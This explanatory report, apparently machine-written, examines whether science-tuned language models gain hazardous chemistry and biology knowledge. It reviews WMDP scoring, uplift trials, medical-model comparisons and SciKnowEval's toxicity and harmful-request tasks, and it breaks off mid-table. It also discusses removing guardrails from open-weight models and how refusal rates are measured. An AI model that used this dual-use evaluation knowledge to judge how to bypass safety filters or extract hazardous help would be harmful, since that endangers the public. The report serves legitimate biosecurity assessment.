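# How chemistry- and biology-tuned language models score on tests of hazardous knowledge

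## What science-tuned models are and how hazardous knowledge is tested

A science-tuned language model, or specialist, is a text-generating AI system trained mainly on scientific writing, or a general-purpose model trained further on such writing. Since 2022, companies and university groups have released many specialists for chemistry, biology and medicine. People use them to answer medical questions, search the research literature or propose molecules. Many are free to download, which matters particularly to hospitals. Jeong, Mani and colleagues note in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) that the price and opacity of commercial models and the privacy of patient data make closed systems hard to adopt.

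Some of the knowledge in these models is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate science but could also be used for harm. Virology that helps a vaccine researcher, for example, may also help someone who wants to cause harm. Some people therefore fear that scientific tuning could make a small, freely available model as dangerous as the strongest general ones. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) warn in *The WMDP Benchmark* that even if a developer keeps hazardous material out of the original training data, users may add it later by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

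How far the fear is justified depends on the knowledge a model contains, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and whether its answers could help anyone do harm. A model can refuse to share extensive knowledge, or answer every dangerous request but get the science wrong.

### Four ways to make a specialist

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, a process called pretraining. What it learns is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

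The most expensive way to make a specialist model is to pretrain a new one on science, as Meta did with Galactica in 2022. The developer controls all the training data, but there is no untuned version for comparison, so nobody can directly measure the effect of the science training.

Continued pretraining avoids most of the cost of training a model from scratch. The developer takes an existing general model, called the base model, and continues its next-word training on a large body of domain text. BioMistral-7B is a typical example, made by training the general model Mistral-7B-Instruct on open-access biomedical articles. According to Jeong and colleagues, this practice became so common that a medical version now typically follows each more capable general model.

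Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests paired with good answers instead of continuous text. The developers of Med42, a family of medical models built on Meta's Llama, used medical exam questions, flashcards and general question-and-answer material. Some of the exam questions came from the same datasets researchers use to score medical models. Jeong and colleagues left Med42 out of their discussion of exam-style results because a high score could reflect training on those datasets.

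In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter chemistry model based on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Its developers alternated reinforcement learning with phases of imitation. They did not expect good results on inorganic chemistry because they had trained the model mainly on organic molecules. The intensive training also removed the base model's ability to hold a conversation or follow general instructions, so a poor score from such a model may reflect a lost ability to take the test.

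### "Small", "open-weight" and "frontier" in December 2026

A frontier generalist is one of the strongest general-purpose models available on the date of a comparison. The date matters because the top models change within weeks. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first on an index that combines many capability tests. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 first on a different index. A specialist model described in a 2024 paper as "matching the frontier" was compared with far weaker models than these.

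An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove the guardrails. Open-weight models are also no longer weak. By Raschka's measure, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. These figures describe general ability, and the lag in biology or chemistry could be longer or shorter.

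There is no official cutoff for a "small" model. The ten medical language models that Jeong and colleagues tested have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight generalist with 501 billion, of which about 23 billion are active at a time. Size can also be judged by the hardware a model needs. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small open models are more likely to have optimised them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than it is on benchmarks. The same caution applies to most specialist models.

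### Three kinds of assessment

Knowledge tests measure whether a model can answer questions correctly. The most important one for this report is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model's tendency to refuse hardly affects its score, because the usual scoring method counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer. A model that would refuse a question in conversation can therefore still get credit for it on the test.

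Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, acknowledge that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that misuse would require, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe. It may be unable to put what it knows together in the right order.

On some knowledge tests, a high score is desirable. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asks models about matters such as toxicity, flammability and first aid, which a model needs to know to warn a chemist properly. It scores requests for harmful help separately, and the rankings differ. Gemini 3 Pro did best on safety knowledge, while Grok 4 did best on the harmful requests. Papers also label tests differently. *SafeSci* files WMDP under "risk", whereas *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) calls it a knowledge benchmark, which fits the way evaluators score it.

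Refusal tests measure a model's willingness to answer dangerous requests. The policy violation rate is the share of these requests that get an answer that breaks a safety policy, so a high rate means weaker safeguards. A model that refused everything would have a rate of zero but be useless to a biologist, so better tests also check whether the model answers requests it should answer. BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. Reflection AI similarly reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests across its harm categories but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones. For an open-weight model, a refusal score describes the version the developer released, which someone else can retrain.

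Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with practical tasks. Researchers give one group a model and another only the internet, then compare what the two achieve. The largest public laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with access to frontier models and 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference well within what chance could produce. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the group with models did get further through the intermediate steps. The pooled estimate of the benefit on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

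For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back through the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that participants had trouble choosing the right materials and method, not just carrying out the work by hand. In one cloning task, the original analysis had counted 56 participants in the model group as requesting the right materials, but only 29 of them used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models contributed to the failures, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The null result is therefore weak evidence about current systems, and it doesn't show that the need for hands-on skill protects against any model, however knowledgeable.

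Desk-based studies report larger gains than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices to work on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates trials since 2023, lists the result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such figures directly with laboratory results, and the advice is sound because answering questions correctly is different from keeping cells alive. The well-known trials used general-purpose models such as Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3, so nearly all measurements of science-tuned models are knowledge scores or refusal scores.

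### The claim in four steps

The fear that tuning could make a small model as dangerous as the strongest general models is justified only if four propositions are all true.

1. Tuning adds domain knowledge: the specialist knows more chemistry, biology or medicine than its base model.
2. Some of the added knowledge is hazardous.
3. The addition is large enough to bring a small model level with a frontier generalist.
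4. A frontier score on a test of hazardous knowledge means frontier danger.

Ordinary science exams test whether tuning adds any domain knowledge. It may not, because general models have already been trained on a great deal of science, possibly including the articles a developer uses for tuning. Hazardous knowledge needs separate tests, such as WMDP, because a specialist model could improve on cardiology questions but not on virology ones, or the reverse. Even a real gain of a few points may leave a small model far behind frontier models.

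Equal scores on a multiple-choice test don't establish that two models are equally dangerous. Some specialists lack a generalist's ability to reason, plan and keep a long conversation on track, so the same score may overstate what they could do for a user. But an open model could be more dangerous than a closed one with equal knowledge, because the company behind a closed model can filter requests and cut off accounts, which nobody can do to a model running on someone's own computer.

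Open models could be unsafe even if the claim is false. A general open-weight model that is three months behind the frontier got there through general training and didn't need tuning on chemistry papers.

### How to read a score

WMDP questions have four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average and raw scores overstate how much a model knows. If a model knows some answers and guesses at random on the rest, the share it knows is (score − 25) / 75. A model that scores 40% would know 20% of the answers, and one that scores 70% would know 60%. This correction is rough, because real models often rule out one or two wrong options.

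Scores also depend on how the model is prompted. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets the question and perhaps an instruction. In few-shot prompting, it first gets a few solved examples, which show the expected form of the answer. Jeong and colleagues stress that results are extremely sensitive to such choices, and they picked the best prompt for each model separately. A specialist model's few-shot score can't be fairly compared with its base model's zero-shot score.

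Then there is chance in the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. WMDP started with 4,157 questions. The present version has 3,668, by the count in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives 408 of them as chemistry and about 1,270 as biology. For a model that gets 70% of the chemistry questions right:

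√(0.70 × 0.30 / 408) ≈ 0.0227, and 1.96 × 0.0227 ≈ 0.044

A score of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so it is compatible with a true score from 65.6% to 74.4%. On the biology questions, the margin for the same score is about 2.5 points.

If two models each score around 70% on the chemistry questions and an analyst has only their totals, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.3 points. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and much of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the margin falls to about 4.4 points, the same as for a single model. The margin grows if the questions come in related groups. On one reading test, Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error. Many reported gains from tuning are only a few points, and a 3-point gain on 408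 questions could easily be due to chance.

To judge how far tuning carries a model towards the frontier, let B be the base model's score, S the specialist's and F the frontier generalist's. The share of the gap closed is

(S − B) / (F − B)

Comparing a specialist only with a frontier model can overstate what tuning added. In a hypothetical case, the specialist scores 75% and the frontier model 80%. If the base model already scored 74%, tuning closed only one sixth of the gap between the base and frontier models, and nearly all of the specialist's knowledge was there before tuning. Comparing the specialist only with its base model can also mislead. In a second hypothetical case, tuning raises the score from 35% to 45%, which is a large gain, but the frontier model scores 85%, so tuning closes only a fifth of the gap. A negative share means that tuning lowered the score.

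Noise in any of the three scores affects the share. Suppose the base model scores 60% on the chemistry questions, the specialist 64% and the frontier model 80%. The share is 20%, but if the specialist's gain has a margin of error of 4.4 points, the share could be anything from slightly below zero to 42%, even if the gap between the frontier and base models were known exactly. When the frontier and base scores are close together, the share becomes almost meaningless.

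To isolate the effect of tuning, evaluators have to run a matched comparison, testing the specialist and its own base model under the same conditions. Developers have often skipped this. Jeong and colleagues checked the original papers for seven families of medical language models and found that only four compared the model with its base, and none tested whether the difference was statistically significant. They also cite a leaderboard on which Llama-3-8B, a general model, beat BioMistral-7B and a medical model with 70 billion parameters. Both medical models were built on older bases, so the ranking mixes the effect of tuning with the progress of general models.

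## Galactica and the biomedical models on ordinary science tests, 2022 to 2024

Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022, contributed a lot to the belief that scientific training could make a model better than larger general ones. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Galactica* that it beat several larger general models on mathematics, chemistry and medicine. Developers of medical models then reported gains from tuning general models on biomedical papers. Most of those gains shrank or disappeared when outside researchers compared the medical models with suitable general ones.

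All of this evidence comes from ordinary tests, such as university exam questions, medical cases and hospital notes, none of which measured hazardous knowledge. The results are therefore relevant only to the first of the four propositions, that tuning adds domain knowledge at all.

### How Meta built Galactica

Most large models of 2022 were trained on huge, loosely filtered collections of web text. Taylor and colleagues wanted to know whether a small, carefully chosen collection could work as well. Their collection had 106 billion tokens (word fragments), while the general models GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on at least 300 billion. About 48 million scientific papers and abstracts supplied 83% of the collection. Most of the rest was code, encyclopedias, textbooks and scientific databases. Filtered web pages made up only 1% of the collection.

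Meta compensated for the small corpus by training Galactica on it a little over four times. Earlier research had suggested that repeating data could harm a model, but Galactica kept improving through four passes, and the largest version began to overfit only at the start of the fifth.

Galactica could also process molecules and proteins written as text. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of characters in a notation called SMILES, and biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Taylor and colleagues put special markers around each string and split it into single characters, instead of the chunks suited to ordinary prose. The database entries used for training paired each string with the substance's name, properties or function, so the model could learn to predict one from the other. To keep this material from crowding out normal language, the team used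 only 2 million of the 110 million compounds in the PubChem database and about half a million of the 227 million protein sequences in UniProt. Other markers set off citations and step-by-step working.

The team trained models in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, and kept the largest small enough to run on a single server.

Taylor and colleagues included practice questions from well-known benchmarks in Galactica's training corpus, which affects how to read its scores. About 181,000 of them came from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They label a benchmark "in-domain" if Galactica had trained on its practice questions and "out-of-domain" if it had not.

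### Galactica against the general models of its day

Galactica's clearest advantage was in recalling formulas. Given the names of 434 equations, the 120B model wrote 68.2% of them correctly in LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting mathematics, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3 at the time. On the chemistry equations alone, Galactica scored 79.6% and GPT-3 scored 61.4%. Galactica also correctly predicted the products of chemical reactions more often, at 43.1% compared with 35.1% for GPT-3.

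The 120B-parameter version of Galactica scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, while Google's 540B-parameter PaLM scored 8.8%. The 30B version of Galactica also beat PaLM. On 57 mostly non-scientific tasks, the 120B model outscored OPT and BLOOM, two larger open general models. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have concluded from these results that data quality mattered more than model size.

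On medical tests, Galactica scored 77.6% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about the findings of research abstracts, compared with a previous best of 72.2%. It scored 52.9% on MedMCQA, compared with 41.0%. But both tests were in-domain, meaning that Galactica's training included questions of the same kind. On MedQA, an out-of-domain set of US medical licensing questions, it scored 44.4%, almost level with the best model fine-tuned for that test. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of training on such questions from the effect of training on scientific papers.

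Galactica compares less favorably with Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters. The scores below are from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and include those of Gopher, an older DeepMind model.

| Subject (number of questions) | Galactica 120B | Gopher 280B | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology (144) | 68.8% | 70.8% | 79.9% |
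| High-school biology (310) | 69.4% | 71.3% | 80.3% |
| College chemistry (100) | 46.0% | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| High-school chemistry (203) | 47.8% | 47.8% | 58.1% |
| Clinical knowledge (265) | 59.2% | 67.2% | 75.1% |
| Virology (166) | 48.2% | 47.0% | 53.6% |

Chinchilla led in all of these subjects with little more than half of Galactica's parameters. On tests of 100 to 166 questions, the margin of error on a difference between two models is more than 10 points, so the gaps in college chemistry and virology could be chance. The gap of almost 11 points in high-school biology is well outside its margin of about 7. The general models also had an advantage, because they were given five solved examples before each question and Galactica was given none.

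Taylor and colleagues suggest that a corpus made mostly of research papers favours graduate-level knowledge over school knowledge. That may explain why Chinchilla did better in the high-school subjects, but it was also far ahead in college biology and clinical knowledge. Its developers had trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 13 times the size of Galactica's corpus. Galactica, the first prominent science model, was therefore already behind a smaller general-purpose model in biology when Meta released it.

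Galactica's handling of molecules and proteins was new for a language model, but limited. The 120B version gave the correct systematic name for 39.2% of molecules held back from training. On six standard tasks of predicting a molecule's effects, it averaged 0.690 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Uni-Mol, a dedicated chemistry model trained on three-dimensional structures and ten times as many molecules, averaged 0.770. Galactica did well on proteins that had a close relative in the training data. On other proteins, increasing the model from 1.3 billion to 120 billion parameters hardly helped, which suggests that it relied more on matching similar sequences than on working out what a protein does.

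### Stated risks and the withdrawn demo

Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica for stereotypes, offensive language and truthfulness. It generally did better than other models, but it still chose the correct answer to only 26% of the questions on TruthfulQA, against 21% for OPT. Their paper does not assess chemical or biological misuse. The model's documentation, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, warns mainly about hallucination, the tendency to present invented material as fact. It notes that training on academic text does not prevent hallucination, especially for less-cited concepts, and advises against production use without safeguards.

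Hallucination also ended the public demo, which Meta took offline on November 17, 2022, three days after launch. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, academics described asking Galactica about their own fields. It used the right vocabulary but got details wrong, for example by mixing up related algorithms. The academics also worried that it would make fake papers easier to produce. Every output carried a warning that it might be unreliable, according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*, but this did little to reassure critics.

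People at Meta later gave similar accounts. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company withdrew the demo so that people would not be misled into using it. She thought the public had expected a product, while Meta was offering a research project. Willison (2023) quotes Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, as saying that the eight-person team was overstretched and had released a base model "without checks".

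So the withdrawal is evidence about Galactica's accuracy, not about whether it held dangerous knowledge. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* describes a content filter on the demo that was crude enough to block queries about AIDS. Meta took down the demo but left the weights available for download, without the filter. The 120B version is still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and later researchers were able to test Galactica on chemical safety and on WMDP.

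### The biomedical models

Like Galactica, the early biomedical models BioGPT and BioMedLM have no base models, because their developers trained them from scratch on biomedical text.

Meta's release of Llama in February 2023 gave developers a strong general model to start from. PMC-LLaMA is Llama with further training on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 medical textbooks. Meditron is Llama 2 with further training on papers and clinical guidelines, and BioMistral is based on Mistral 7B. OpenBioLLM was built on Llama 3 in 2024, and its developers have not disclosed its training data.

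Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, tested PMC-LLaMA against a general model, LLaMA 2 13B, on 12 datasets. The tasks included finding disease names in text, classifying documents, answering medical questions and summarising papers. The team fine-tuned both models on each task's training examples. LLaMA 2 did better on 10 of the 12 datasets. On PubMedQA, it scored 80.4% and PMC-LLaMA scored 76.8%. PMC-LLaMA's developers had reported a similar score of 77.9%, so an unfavourable set-up is unlikely to explain the result.

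PMC-LLaMA was built on the first Llama but compared with Llama 2, so the two were not quite matched. The result suggests that moving to the next general model helped more than training on millions of biomedical papers, though it does not show that the medical training was useless.

### Comparing medical models with their own bases

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) ran matched comparisons of seven medical language models on medical exam questions. For most models, they tried 110 combinations of prompt format and solved examples and chose the one that scored best on separate questions before running the test. They counted a win or loss only when the difference was statistically significant.

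With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical model beat its base model in 12.1% of cases, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Wins and losses were both well above the roughly 2.5% each that chance would produce if tuning had no effect, and tuning lowered scores about three times as often as it raised them. BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that consistently beat its base, and both models scored fairly poorly. When the team used a single fixed prompt for every model and skipped the significance test, the medical models looked better than they were.

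Exams may be a poor guide to hospital work, so Jeong and colleagues extended their study to ten medical models and added questions about real clinical notes. On those questions, the medical models won in 26.7% of cases, tied in 16.7% and lost in 56.7%. Clinical notes contain abbreviations, jargon and grammatical errors, and are very different from the journal articles that developers had used to train most of these models.

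Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, looked for tests that the medical models had probably not seen in tuning. They used 140 case questions from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and several tasks on clinical documents. They had expected the medical models to do better than the generalist ones, but concluded that they generally did worse.

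The case results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Each cell in the table gives the medical model's score, then the general model's. The third column shows the model the developers started from, mostly as Jeong and colleagues list it.

| Medical model | General model in the test | Actual base | JAMA cases | NEJM cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 66.4% / 65.0% | 74.1% / 74.6% |
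| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | 17.9% / 57.1% | 30.0% / 64.3% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 27.9% / 52.1% | 37.2% / 46.4% |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-7B | 12.9% / 44.3% | 4.9% / 26.8% |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | Llama-2-70B | 49.3% / 45.7% | 38.9% / 43.5% |
| Med42-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | Llama-2-70B | 52.9% / 45.7% | 56.5% / 43.5% |
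| JSL-MedMNX-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B, version unclear | 53.6% / 52.1% | 46.7% / 46.4% |

Only OpenBioLLM-70B was clearly compared with its own base model, and the two scored about the same. The three large drops in score come from comparisons between mismatched models. OpenBioLLM-8B and Meditron-7B were built from plain versions of Llama, but Dorfner and colleagues compared them with versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions. BioMistral was compared with a newer release of Mistral than the one it was built from, which may help explain why it beat its own base model in one study and scored far below a general model in the other.

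Some of the lowest scores cannot measure medical knowledge. Meditron-7B scored 4.9% on the NEJM cases, where random guessing among five options would score about 20%. Its first answers were incomprehensible, and Dorfner and colleagues had to rearrange the prompt to get usable ones. Failing to answer in the form the test requires is a real defect for users, but it is little evidence of what the model learned from the medical papers.

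### Why tuning may add so little

Dorfner and colleagues think that the general models' training data probably already included the papers. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, seven times as many as Llama 2. The full texts from PubMed Central, the main free archive of biomedical articles, came to 23 billion tokens by the Galactica paper's count. That is equivalent to about 0.15% of Llama 3's training data, so the whole archive could easily have been included. Meta has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it was.

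If this explanation is right, tuning should help most when the base model has seen little of the subject. BioMistral's gain over a weak base fits that prediction, although medical models built on Llama 2 did not gain consistently either. But Galactica kept improving through four passes over the same papers, so a model can still learn from text it has already seen, which casts some doubt on the explanation.

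The explanation applies only to material in the base model's training data. If a developer had removed dangerous virology from that data, papers on the subject would be new to the model, and tuning on them could add much more than it did in these medical tests. Li and colleagues warned about this situation.

Forgetting is another possible cause, because training on new text changes the parameters that hold a model's older abilities and can overwrite those abilities. The best evidence is OpenBioLLM-70B, because it was compared fairly with its base model. It matched the base on the case questions but scored 62.9%, against the base's 91.7%, on a test of recognising when a long patient record does not contain the answer. It was also worse at summarising patients' problems and assigning diagnosis codes. Tuning seems to have left its medical knowledge roughly unchanged and damaged other skills.

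Dorfner and colleagues also suggest that continued pretraining causes more forgetting than instruction tuning alone. They say that BioMistral and Meditron, which had continued pretraining, fell further than instruction-tuned models such as ClinicalCamel and OpenBioLLM. Their case scores do not support this well. OpenBioLLM-8B fell 39 points behind its general counterpart on the JAMA cases, further than BioMistral (24) or Meditron (31), and it also did worse than both on the NEJM cases. The instruction-tuned models that fell less had 70 billion parameters, while BioMistral and Meditron-7B had 7 billion, so size could explain the pattern just as well. The team says its data is too limited for a firm conclusion.

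Finally, medical models may have been overfitted to exams. ClinicalCamel's training data included 4,000 MedQA questions, and developers who repeatedly check their models against the same public tests will tend to release whichever version scores best on them. An overfitted model should do well on exams and poorly elsewhere, but Jeong and colleagues found few wins even on exam questions. Overfitting therefore cannot be the main reason that tuning failed to help, though it better explains why developers believed that tuning had helped.

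Jeong and colleagues gave the medical models and their base models equal practice by fine-tuning both on each test's own training questions. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6% higher on exam questions but had no significant advantage on clinical notes. Because practice was equal, the small lead on exams is probably the best estimate of how much usable knowledge the biomedical papers had added to models of that period.

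### Where domain training did help

Med42-70B is the strongest exception among the medical models in these comparisons. It beat Llama-2-70B-chat by 13 points on the NEJM cases, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Its developers had trained it on exam questions, but probably not on these cases, so memorised answers do not fully explain the gain. The comparison still does not isolate medical knowledge, because the two models also differed in their instruction-following training.

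Small specialised models also did very well on narrow tasks. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4 with older biomedical models, much smaller than PMC-LLaMA, that had each been fine-tuned for one task. At finding disease names in text, the best of these scored 0.91 out of 1 and GPT-4 scored 0.60. At identifying relations between substances, genes or diseases, the older models averaged 0.79 and GPT-4 averaged 0.33. Most of this advantage seems to come from fine-tuning on the task, because LLaMA 2 13B, a general model, reached 0.87 on disease names after fine-tuning on the same examples. On MedQA, which tests medical knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4 beat the older models by 71.6% to 42.0%. Answering questions is closer to what worries people about hazardous knowledge than finding names in text.

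The largest gain came from mathematics. Google created Minerva by training PaLM, a very large model, further on mathematical text. In the MATH results listed by Taylor and colleagues, Minerva scored 33.6% and PaLM 8.8% with the same kind of prompt. Half of PaLM's original training data was social media conversation, so it may have lacked technical text. That fits the idea that tuning helps when it supplies something the base model has not already learned.

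Newer medical models may also gain more from domain tuning than those of 2023 and 2024. In Google's own tests, its MedGemma medical models, released in 2025, scored higher on medical exam questions than the general Gemma 3 models they were built on. The studies by Jeong and Dorfner predate MedGemma. They show that the common method of the time, further training on public biomedical papers, usually added little to a good general model, but this result may not hold for all domain tuning.

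## Chemistry-tuned models on toxicity and laboratory safety, 2024

Tuning should help more in chemistry than in medicine. General models are trained on a lot of medical prose, but those of 2023 could barely interpret molecules written in SMILES notation. In 2024 several research groups tuned open models on this kind of material, and the tuned models became much better at handling molecules. Researchers also tested them on toxicity, laboratory safety and harmful requests, which are closer to hazardous knowledge than medical exams are. On toxicity and laboratory safety, the closest thing to a matched comparison shows almost no gain from tuning.

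### Four families of chemistry models

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe ChemDFM-13B, a model from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *Developing ChemDFM as a Large Language Foundation Model for Chemistry*. They started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model and continued its pretraining on 34 billion tokens from 3.9 million chemistry papers and 1,400 textbooks. They then instruction-tuned it on 2.7 million examples. About a million of these were quiz and exam questions, mostly from middle-school exams. In the rest, the model had to describe molecules, design them from a description, translate between chemical names, complete reactions or predict properties. The team mixed in about twice as much general material at this stage to preserve the model's ordinary language skills.

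ChemLLM, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has versions with 7 and 20 billion parameters. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the smaller version as the general model InternLM2-7B, instruction-tuned on 7 million chemistry questions and answers. LlaSMol, from Ohio State University, is Mistral 7B instruction-tuned on requests to describe and generate molecules.

Researchers have tuned several models on Mol-Instructions, a dataset of requests about molecules and proteins. The most relevant here is MolInst-Llama3-8B. Judging by its Hugging Face name, llama3-instruct-molinst-molecule-8b, it is Llama-3-8B-Instruct tuned on only the molecule part of the dataset.

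### ChemDFM's lead over GPT-4

Zhao and colleagues reported that ChemDFM beat GPT-4 on a large share of chemical tasks, despite being much smaller. Given a molecule in SMILES notation, ChemDFM wrote the correct formula 73% of the time, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4. It correctly predicted the product of a reaction 49% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4.

ChemDFM's other leads over GPT-4, on predicting a reaction's yield (81.0% to 78.2%) and on working back from a product to its ingredients (12.0% to 11.4%), could easily be chance, because the standard form of each test used only 100 examples. GPT-4 was clearly better at choosing a reagent from a list (45.3% to 23.7%). On that task, ChemDFM often wrote a new answer instead of copying one of the options.

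Models tuned on molecules did not always outperform GPT-4 either. When asked to write a molecule that fits a description, ChemDFM matched the reference exactly in 45% of cases, GPT-4 in 17.4%, and an earlier Mol-Instructions model in 0.2%.

ChemDFM also did far better than GPT-4 at predicting from a molecule's structure whether it is toxic. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, ChemDFM scored 79.8 on Tox21 and 89.9 on ClinTox, two standard datasets for this task. GPT-4 scored 55.2 and 51.6.

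This result is less alarming than it sounds because ChemDFM was trained on the task itself. Its tuning data included 102,000 examples from MoleculeNet, the collection that contains both datasets. Zhao and colleagues made sure that no test molecule shared its core structure with a training molecule, so ChemDFM could not simply have memorised the answers. Uni-Mol, which is not a language model, scored 79.6 and 91.9, so the ability existed before anyone built it into a language model.

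In *SciDFM*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with their own science model, which they had trained from scratch and then tuned partly on ChemDFM's instruction data. It scored 75.6 on Tox21 and 98.5 on ClinTox. Their table labels the general model GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), but all five of its scores are identical to those ChemDFM's developers obtained from GPT-4 in January. The label is probably a mistake, so the table isn't reliable evidence about GPT-4o.

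### How SciKnowEval works

*SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested all four families on the same questions as the leading general models. The benchmark has 70,203 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, divided into 78 tasks. The tasks fall into five levels, which are named after stages of learning in a Confucian text and correspond to memory, comprehension, reasoning, discernment and application.

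The fourth level, discernment, is the relevant one for hazardous knowledge, although it has only 7.5% of the questions. In both biology and chemistry it consists of three tasks:

- predicting toxicity, of proteins in biology and of molecules in chemistry
- answering questions from Zhejiang University's laboratory safety exam
- responding to harmful requests, where the only correct response is a refusal

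The toxicity answers come from scientific databases. For the chemistry requests, GPT-4o received the name of a substance from a public list of hazardous chemicals and wrote a dangerous question about it. GPT-4o also wrote many of the questions at other levels and graded most of the open-ended answers, which might raise its own scores somewhat. Its grading can't have helped it on toxicity and laboratory safety, because those questions have fixed answers.

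The team tested 26 models, eight of them scientific. Because some tasks were scored by accuracy and others by text similarity, the team ranked the models from 1 to 26 on each task and averaged the ranks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, with an average rank of 3.71, and GPT-4o second, with 4.68. The highest-ranked scientific model was ChemDFM-13B in 14th place, one place behind the general model Llama-3-8B. ChemLLM-20B was 15th, MolInst-Llama3-8B 16th and Galactica-30B 21st. The last four places went to SciGLM-6B (a general science model from Tsinghua University), ChemLLM-7B, the 6.7-billion-parameter Galactica and LlaSMol.

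It is a little unfair to judge chemistry models on physics. But on chemistry alone ChemDFM was 13th, and LlaSMol was still last.

### Specialists against their general counterparts

The table pairs three specialist models with general models from the same family. Each cell gives the specialist model's average rank on the chemistry tasks, followed by the general model's. A lower number is better.

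| Pair | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning | Discernment | Application | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-13B / Llama-2-13B-Chat | 9.5 / 23.3 | 15.1 / 19.9 | 11.7 / 20.9 | 14.3 / 15.0 | 12.0 / 18.3 | 12.7 / 19.9 |
| LlaSMol / Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.3 / 21.5 | 24.7 / 20.0 | 21.7 / 21.1 | 26.0 / 13.0 | 17.0 / 24.7 | 22.1 / 20.3 |
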